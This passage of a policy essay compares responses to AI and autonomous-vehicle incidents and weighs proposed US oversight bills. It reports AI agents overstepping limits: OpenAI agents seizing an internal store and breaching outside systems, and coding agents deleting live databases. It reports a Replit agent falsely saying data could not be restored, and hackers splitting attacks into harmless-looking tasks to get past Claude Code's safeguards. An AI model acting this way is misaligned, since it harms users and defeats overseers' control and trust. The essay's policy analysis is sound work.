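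In its November 2019 report, the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the main cause, but it also blamed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's weak oversight. Arizona had attracted Uber by requiring very little of companies that tested self-driving cars. In December 2016, Uber had put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without the testing permit California required. California revoked the cars' registrations within about a week, and Uber moved them to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them.

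Arizona Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's self-driving tests eight days after Herzberg's death, so a state with hardly any rules could also act fast. But Arizona had never asked Uber to show that its tests were safe, and the state acted only after someone had died. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Prosecutors found the company not criminally liable, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and got three years of probation.

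The NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, to make developers submit safety assessments, but NHTSA kept them voluntary. In June 2021, three years after the Tempe death, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. It used its existing power to demand information from carmakers, so it didn't need Congress. Companies had to report serious crashes within one day and also had to report minor ones, which makes the order much better for detecting early signs of trouble than California's injury-based rule for AI models that escape control. NHTSA could also weaken the order without Congress, and in 2025 it extended the one-day deadline to five days.

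#### Cruise loses its permits

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, after concluding that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented what happened. The DMV said that Cruise had first shown the agency a video that ended before the dragging. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that its staff had tried to show regulators the whole video but had connection problems, and that the staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

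Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide that week. Its chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis a year later. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million because its reports under the 2021 order had left out the dragging. Cruise might have recovered if it had misled only journalists, but it needed regulators' trust to resume driverless service.

#### Waymo and the freeways

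On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and a video of this spread widely online. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed the ban on 11 November. The department found an "imminent hazard" to the public because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, including in May.

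The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can still use ordinary streets. To return to the freeways, it must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

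The DMV could act within days because its permit system was already in place. Waymo needed the department's permission to drive on the freeways, and the rules let the department restrict a permit first and settle any dispute afterward. It did not have to persuade a legislature or prove in court that Waymo had harmed anyone. It could also choose a narrow remedy. Officials might have hesitated over an incident without injuries if their only options had been to do nothing or close the whole service.

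Because Waymo needs a permit, it also has to show that its cars are safe before the ban is lifted, whereas in a lawsuit the other side would have to show that they were dangerous. Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company also halted freeway rides in all its other markets, although the order covers only California. Waymo has strong reasons to cooperate with a regulator whose approval it needs again.

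California has no such hold over OpenAI. In mid-November, four months after OpenAI's agents carried out the hack, the Long Beach Post reported that the state was suing the company over it.

A permit system does not guarantee that faults get fixed. Waymo had paused freeway rides in several cities in May to improve how its cars handled construction zones, and the DMV noted that the November incursions happened despite earlier restrictions and corrections. Cars are easier to supervise than AI agents under test because they drive in public, where bystanders can film them.

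None of these accidents created the permit system, which California's legislature ordered in 2012, six years before the fatal crash in Tempe. The DMV's speed therefore suggests that it helps to have a regulator in place before an accident, but it isn't evidence that an accident will lead to the creation of one.

### Spying, sabotage and theft

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into other organisations. Two months later it disclosed the campaign and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state, which China denied. The hackers had pretended to work for a security company testing its clients' defences, and had split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people stepped in for a few important decisions. The hackers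 targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but got into only a few. The agent sometimes reported stolen passwords that didn't work.

Anthropic spent ten days tracing the campaign. It banned the accounts, warned the organisations and informed the authorities. Some security researchers objected that it had not published the technical details that would let others check its findings or look for the same intruders. Senator Chris Murphy quickly called for urgent AI regulation, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Anthropic was frightening people into rules that would destroy its open-source competitors. A House committee held a hearing in December, but no new duties for developers followed.

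#### The water utilities

In late July 2026, hackers began attacking the control systems of American water utilities. Officials suspected Iran, which was at war with the United States. Early counts were unreliable. *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026) reports at least 30 systems in 12 states, but *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports more than 30 in Minnesota alone.

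In Braham, Minnesota, a city of fewer than 2,000 people, the hackers shut down the controls of the treatment plant and the well. Officials asked residents to save water and restored the system within hours. Some utilities told people to boil their water as a precaution, but as of 10 August there were no reports of major problems with drinking water.

Security agencies responded first. The FBI had issued a nationwide warning by 2 August, according to *FBI Issues Nationwide Warning After Suspected Iranian Hackers Targeted Water Systems* (Curl, 2026). A "Water Watch Center" to help small utilities followed within a week, as reported in *New ‘Water Watch Center’ launched to help small utilities stop cyberattacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

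Congress then split over whether utilities needed rules or money. On 10 August, Democratic senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would let the Environmental Protection Agency order utilities to fix weaknesses. Willson calls the bill a second attempt at an approach that Republican states and industry groups had defeated three years earlier. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the relevant committee, thought utilities mainly lacked resources.

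A bipartisan House bill from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, also relied on funding. It would authorise $100 million between 2027 and 2031 for CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to give operators of critical infrastructure free access to frontier AI models (Starks, 2026, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*). Small, rural and publicly owned operators would come first. Congress would still have to appropriate the money in separate bills, and the administration has cut CISA's funding significantly.

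The water attacks may not belong among AI incidents. A former CISA official told Willson that experts had known for decades about the weaknesses the hackers exploited, and breaking in that way doesn't require AI. Gottheimer argued that AI had accelerated the threat without creating it. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos made a similar point at the Senate hearing in September, where Liu quotes him as saying that AI is "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry". In the failed attack on Monterrey's water utility, an AI system pointed the attacker towards the industrial controls and rapidly tried thousands of passwords, which a person could have done more slowly.

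Gottheimer's bill treats AI as the remedy, regardless of what the attackers used. It would make frontier developers suppliers to the government but impose no obligations on them for the risk that their models might help the next attacker.

#### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The hackers prepared for five months, according to the company's own investigation, summarized in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). In June an engineer downloaded a tampered programming tool. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the hackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, and invented a company to interview him. After several rounds of interviews, they sent him a coding test that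 contained malware.

On 20 October the hackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers. They emptied the first five wallets within four minutes.

People disagreed about how much AI had mattered:

- Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, told the Oxford Union that AI was helping attackers, according to Ingham (2026), in *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*.
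- Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were* "vibe coding", blamed the staff's habit of letting AI write their software.
- Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, put AI's main contribution in the future, expecting it to "turbocharge" such thefts soon.
- Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thought only the use of the victim's own AI tool was new. He went through the other steps in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* and concluded: "None of it required a model."

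Segal's view fits the published sequence of events best. The fake recruiter, the infected file and the stolen credentials are all old methods, and the AI tool appears in one of several steps. Zhao's explanation is also convenient for Binance, because a general rise in AI hacking is less embarrassing than a transfer system that one script could empty. But Segal has an interest too, because he sells protection against suspicious video calls. And Binance has not explained what its AI tool did, so outsiders cannot tell whether the hackers would have succeeded without it.

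Police and financial investigators led the response to the Binance theft. The FBI blamed North Korea two days after the theft, Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, and asked crypto companies to block the stolen funds. North Korea denied responsibility. By 12 November the Justice Department had court approval to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion, part of $2.7 billion that crypto platforms had frozen, according to *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026).

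Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, demanded tougher rules for crypto the day after the Binance theft. Her statement, *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Responds to $6.3 Billion Binance Hack* (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, 2026), does not mention AI. The omission is weak evidence about her priorities, because Binance did not disclose the role of its AI tool until four days later.

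Segal also raised a problem that applies to many workplaces. An engineer who reports that he suspects a job interview infected his computer has to admit to his employer that he was looking for another job. Segal proposes that employers promise in advance not to punish such reports, much as the FAA does for pilots.

### Whether a foreign culprit protects developers

Investigators suspected a foreign state in all three cases, and none of the cases had led to a new rule for AI developers. This fits the idea that the response shifts towards security agencies when a foreign enemy is involved. Officials can present the event as an attack on the country, and the company whose product the attackers used can present itself as another victim.

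But the reason may be that the crime was deliberate, not the culprit's nationality. Any deliberate crime gives people somebody to blame other than the toolmaker. The FBI also investigates thefts by Americans. When an American soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, but no rule for developers followed that case either.

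The Cyber Safety Review Board's report on Microsoft is also a clear exception, because it blamed the company even though the hackers were linked to China. The board had a duty to ask what the victim had done wrong, a duty the FBI usually does not have.

Schiff, Klobuchar and Waters all proposed rules even though the culprits were foreign, but their proposals would regulate the organisations that hackers broke into, not the companies that build AI. That is reasonable for the water attacks and the Binance theft, where better passwords and tighter permissions would probably have prevented more harm than any rule for AI developers. It is less reasonable for the 2025 spying campaign, where the main defence was the developer's own monitoring and no public body checked how well it worked.

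### Coding agents that deleted data

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was using it to build an application. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and the agent wrongly reported that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised within days and offered a refund. The company also began to separate test databases from live ones automatically.

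In December 2025 an Amazon cloud service in part of China went down for 13 hours. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had deleted and rebuilt the system it was working on. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad permissions rather than the AI, but started requiring a second person to review access to live systems.

The following April, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, said that a coding agent had deleted its live database and backups in nine seconds. The hosting company, Railway, recovered the data and changed its system to delay such deletions.

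Regulators played no visible part in any of these cases. The simplest explanation is that the injured party, unlike Hugging Face, usually had a contract with the supplier. Lemkin could ask Replit for his money back. The customers had also chosen to use an agent and had some control over what it could access. Suppliers wanted to keep these customers and could change a setting in days. The customers mostly lost time and recoverable data, so a lawsuit would seldom have been worth its cost, particularly as software contracts usually limit what the supplier has to pay.

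Private remedies are probably the right outcome for accidents of this size. A public investigation into each deleted database would waste money, and the people who bear the loss can take their business elsewhere. But private remedies spread slowly. Replit's new setting protected only Replit's customers, not Amazon or PocketOS, where an agent also had enough access to destroy a live system. Companies that settle quietly have no duty to tell anyone what went wrong, and the public knows about these three accidents only because two customers complained online and a newspaper found sources inside Amazon.

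Private remedies also work poorly for people who have no contract with the agent's supplier. The rental firms that relied on PocketOS had not chosen its coding agent, but they could not see their bookings while the data was missing. As more businesses run on software that agents maintain, more of the people hurt by an error will have no such contract.

### The cases compared

These cases are few, and most are well known because something went badly wrong or someone complained in public. The kinds of incident also differ in several ways. For example, driverless cars need permits and endanger strangers on public roads, and both facts may partly explain why the DMV acted quickly. The times in the table run from the event to the first significant action, except in the spying case, where the date of the first attack is not public.

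| Incident | Victims | Main responder | Time to act | Lasting change by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uber test car, 2018 | One pedestrian killed | Governor of Arizona | 8 days | Uber left the business, no federal permit system |
| Cruise taxi, 2023 | One pedestrian badly hurt | California DMV | 22 days | Cruise's service ended |
| Waymo on freeways, 2026 | Nobody hurt | California DMV | 6 days | Too early to judge |
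| Spying with Claude Code, 2025 | About 30 organisations targeted | Anthropic | 10 days to trace it after detection | Banned accounts, no new duty for developers |
| Water utilities, 2026 | Utilities in at least 12 states, and their customers | FBI and state officials | About a week | A help centre for small utilities, with bills proposed |
| Binance theft, 2026 | The exchange and its customers | FBI and Justice Department | 2 days | Part of the money frozen, no new rule on AI |
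| Coding agents, 2025 to 2026 | Mostly the agents' own users | Suppliers and employers | Usually days | Changed settings and reviews, no public duty |

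## The oversight bodies proposed after July 2026, compared

California could take Waymo's cars off its freeways within six days because it already had a permit system. No federal agency has similar power over companies that build AI models. Between July and November 2026, members of Congress proposed several ways to create such a power, or at least to make someone responsible for investigating incidents. None of the proposals had become law by early December. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

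### A bill older than the incident

Work on the most detailed proposal began before the attack on Hugging Face. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan then cut the draft to 74 pages and introduced it as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the week OpenAI admitted the agents behind the attack were its own. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who had backed the June draft, immediately cited the attack, calling it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in the announcement from Rep. Lori Trahan.

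The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. It covers developers whose models pass California's computing threshold, and gives bigger companies more duties:

- Every such developer would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had happened.
- Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an outside audit every year.
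- Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period would also need an auditor with a federal licence. The auditor would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were adequate, including for models it uses only internally.

The licensed auditors could demand unredacted records and question staff. They would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of causing a catastrophe, which would be difficult. In 2010 the Department of Homeland Security still had no sound method for weighing the risk of terrorism, which has a much longer record than AI catastrophes.

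The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill defines catastrophe using California's thresholds for casualties and damage. A first order would last up to 45 days. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds by any other route.

Companies have a recent reason to want a fixed procedure. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

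### Shutdown orders, standards and investigations

On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require companies to report incidents and to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their most powerful models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, slowdown or suspension in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) puts the fines at up to $2 million a day for having no switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order.

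According to Rep. Ted Lieu's website, the bill would apply to companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally to models that took at least $100 million of computing to develop. CISA would settle the details, including which incidents count. Lieu justifies the bill by saying that powerful systems can "go rogue" and that the government needs clear authority to stop them.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, focused on testing. His July bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would set up an AI Risk Board inside NIST to develop tests and best practices. Its members would come from government, AI companies and outside research. Companies would have to give the NSA access to each frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Companies, university researchers and others could voluntarily report incidents to NIST.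 Some of the text is probably old, because it directs the NSA to use resources from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

In September Warner proposed an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to it on 29 September, the day of the White House accord. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* repeats a report, however, that Cruz was negotiating an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune. People who knew about the talks said the main motive was Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

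Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations 37 years after he requested the GAO report on the Morris worm as a congressman. The board would have five members serving five-year terms, with no more than three from one party, according to Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*. It could subpoena witnesses but would not assign fault. It would examine agents' attacks on federal computer systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses.

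Markey argues that the public cannot depend on companies to disclose their own failures, and an Australian case supports him. OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by the country's social services agency in June. OpenAI found out in August, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company told his government only on 10 September, in a message to a general inbox.

The bill that Bernie Sanders unveiled on 23 September goes much further. It would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, Barrett reports.

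In November, members of both parties proposed a board to review cyber and AI incidents. DiMolfetta links the proposal to a series of technology outages, so escaped agents were not the only concern behind it. The same month, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. As Johnson describes it, companies would have to publish and enforce safety frameworks, disclose how they use AI for autonomous research, and set up ways to work with officials and outside researchers. They could face civil penalties for violations.

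| Proposal | What sets it off | Main powers | Who would be in charge | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Loss of control, deception of the developer, access to or theft of weights, or catastrophic harm | Collect reports, license auditors, suspend models | Commerce secretary and an under secretary | Introduced in July, apparently through committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An emergency such as a loss of control | Order a company to shut down or limit a model | Homeland Security, with rules from CISA | Introduced 23 July |
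| Warner's July bill | A planned release, or a voluntary report | Test models, recommend good practice | A board in NIST, and the NSA | Introduced in July. Cruz objected to Warner's later AI Safety Board |
| Sanders's bill | No incident needed | Ban superintelligence, police the industry | A new Cabinet department | Unveiled 23 September |
| Markey's board | An agent's attack on federal systems or critical infrastructure, or a near miss | Subpoena witnesses, investigate | Five members with fixed terms | Introduced in September |
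| Cyber and AI review board | A cyber or AI incident | Review what happened | A new board | Proposed in November |
| SAFE AI Act | A company's failure to meet its duties | Impose civil penalties | Federal government | Outline only |

### How well they would last

All of these proposals would rest on a statute, which the Cyber Safety Review Board lacked. Markey's board, which closely resembles the NTSB, would have two other features that Lewis linked to survival: fixed terms and a limit on how many members can come from one party. Its weakness is that few people would depend on it day to day. Chemical companies lobbied to save the Chemical Safety Board, but AI developers have not shown that they want an investigator with subpoena power.

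The FRONTIER Act gives its office little protection. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that only one line, in the list of definitions, creates the office. That line lets the commerce secretary appoint the under secretary, with no Senate vote, fixed term or party limit. The under secretary could charge large developers for the cost of registering them, but the bill provides no money for reading incident reports or overseeing auditors. That money would have to come from the annual budget, unlike the funding for New York's new AI office or the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of public companies.

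However, the office would have stronger supporters than Markey's board. Licensed auditors would owe their business to the law, and developers would want to keep a single national rule. Patashnik found that reforms last when people have come to rely on them. The under secretary could also correct mistakes by rewriting the rules for safety frameworks, as the PCAOB did with its first auditing standard. But the under secretary could only raise the computing threshold, so Congress would have to act again if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing.

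Opponents of a strong federal office say it would concentrate too much power. The FRONTIER Act gives them some grounds, because the commerce secretary could issue a first suspension order on a preliminary judgment, and courts could not normally review it until a final order followed. A secretary could threaten a company that had annoyed the White House with such an order. The bill does require a hearing if the company asks for one, and the secretary would have to send Congress a copy of any order within three days. Earlier court review would be a better safeguard.

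The kill switch bill needs no new agency that could later be abolished. But it relies on CISA to write the rules, and the administration has cut CISA's funding. Warner's July bill has good hosts in NIST and the NSA, as CERT/CC did in Carnegie Mellon's software institute. Its board would mostly give advice, but companies could well resist handing over their model weights.

The worry about competition with China applies most strongly to Sanders's ban, which would stop American companies and leave Chinese ones free to continue. It is a much weaker objection to a board that investigates accidents, because writing an incident report takes little of a frontier developer's time or computing power.

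The new House AI caucus might help some of the narrower bills because, according to Smalley, its three chairs include Moran, of the kill switch bill, and Beyer, of the SAFE AI Act.

### The first 30 days after the July break-in

Suppose all these laws had been in force, with their rules written and staff hired, before OpenAI's agents attacked anyone. Day 1 is 9 July, when an agent took over a customer's application at Modal. Hugging Face announced the attack on day 8, and OpenAI realised on day 12 that its agents were responsible. Day 30 is 7 August, almost three weeks before OpenAI published its account of the warnings it had missed.

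Under the **FRONTIER Act**, the under secretary might have received a report before day 1. The bill counts any loss of control as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the internal software store. If that was a loss of control, the 72-hour reporting deadline would have fallen on 8 July, the day before the attack on Modal and three days before agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

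But the bill doesn't define "loss of control". OpenAI could have argued that it regained control when it took the store offline. The deadline would then have been day 15, three days after OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in. Hugging Face could have used the same reporting channel by day 8, since it is open to the public, although the under secretary would only have to read reports from developers.

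The under secretary could then have ordered a special assessment. The licensed auditor would have had a legal right of access to the logs, staff and systems, so it could have asked why employees let the test continue on 27 June. METR and Redwood Research, by contrast, had to work from questions that OpenAI had agreed to. The office would learn of a near miss if a model had escaped control, but probably not if the safeguards had stopped it.

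Under the **AI Kill Switch Act**, Homeland Security could not have ordered a shutdown on day 8, because nobody yet knew whose model it was. OpenAI could already stop its own agents, and a mandatory switch would not have prevented its mistake, which was to restart the tests. The reporting duty might have prevented the restart if CISA's rules had covered the takeover of the store and an official had told OpenAI to keep the tests suspended. Roll Call and Politico mention no power to demand logs. Whether near misses reached the government would depend on CISA's rules.

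**Markey's board.** Hugging Face's servers are not a federal system and probably not critical infrastructure, so the board might have had to treat the attack as a near miss for something more important. Its clearest grounds for an inquiry, the agents' access to data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, became public only in September. If the board had taken the case, it could have questioned OpenAI's on-call staff under subpoena within the 30 days. Johnson mentions subpoenas for witnesses but not for records, so the board's right to the logs is less certain. A full report would have taken much longer, as NTSB reports often do.

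Under Warner's July bill, the NSA would have had access to GPT-5.6 Sol but not to the research model behind most of the agents, because OpenAI never planned to release that model. Near misses fit the bill's broad definition of a safety incident, but reporting would be voluntary and nobody could compel disclosure of the logs.

The remaining proposals would probably have done little in 30 days. The SAFE AI Act could have led to a penalty later if OpenAI had broken its own framework. A review board might have only started its work by then, since the old cyber board took about five months to publish its first report. Sanders's ban would have mattered only if its definition of superintelligence covered the models OpenAI was testing.

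Even under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must report an incident to the government but need not tell the victim, so Hugging Face would still have had no right to be notified.

### The fight over state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) identifies the targeted laws as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. States could still protect children and consumers, and enforce general laws such as those against hacking.

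Rep. Jay Obernolte presents preemption as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Developers have a fair complaint that, from January 2027, a company could have to report the same accident to California and New York by different deadlines. The federal definition of an incident is also broader than the one those two states share, so on paper preemption would replace a weak reporting rule with a stronger one.

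Opponents doubt that the stronger rule would work in practice. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to preemption and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations. *Congress moves at tech pace* slightly corrects the second objection by noting that an employee could use the public reporting channel, but the bill drops the June draft's protection against being fired for it. Such protection matters because a team at OpenAI knew about the agents' message board in May. The same essay warns that states could lose their laws even if the federal replacement later failed in court.

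The bill's timetable could also create a gap of up to six months when companies don't have to report incidents to anyone. The bill sets no starting date for preemption, which would presumably apply as soon as the president signed, but the under secretary would have 180 days to open the reporting channel. Large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks.

Preemption would also continue if the commerce secretary left the under secretary's post empty or Congress gave the office no money. State attorneys general could sue under the federal law, but only after opting in under rules the under secretary must write. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stopped much of its work in 2025, states could still enforce their own consumer laws. Congress could reduce this risk by letting state AI laws take effect again whenever the federal office misses its deadlines.

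The dispute has already shaped the bill more than the break-in has. Between June and July, the sponsors narrowed preemption from AI development in general to the subjects the federal law would cover, but they also removed the three-year limit. Rep. Lori Trahan says the narrowing resolved the main objection of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that now supports the bill. The break-in is unlikely to explain that change, because the new text came out the same week as OpenAI's admission.

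Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry disliked the audits in the bill's June draft. Developers have more reason to accept audits if they no longer have to follow state rules. Many Republicans would lose their main reason to vote for new duties if the bill didn't preempt state law, but preemption would require some Democrats and safety groups to give up existing state laws in exchange for an office that might never function. The break-in gives both sides new arguments but doesn't change what either would have to give up. A similar disagreement has blocked a national data security law since 2005, even after the Equifax breach.

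The pressure to settle may be greater this time, because a developer's costs rise with each state that passes its own law. But delay helps anyone who prefers the state laws. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One of them, apparently the FRONTIER Act, would require incident reports and outside audits.

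Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November (Starks, 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*). They can bring their own bills to a vote from January, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. Democrats will therefore probably need Republican support, and preemption of the state laws is the most obvious thing they can offer in return. If they refuse to offer it, or if Republicans ask for too much, the state laws will stay in place, along with their narrow definition of what developers must report.
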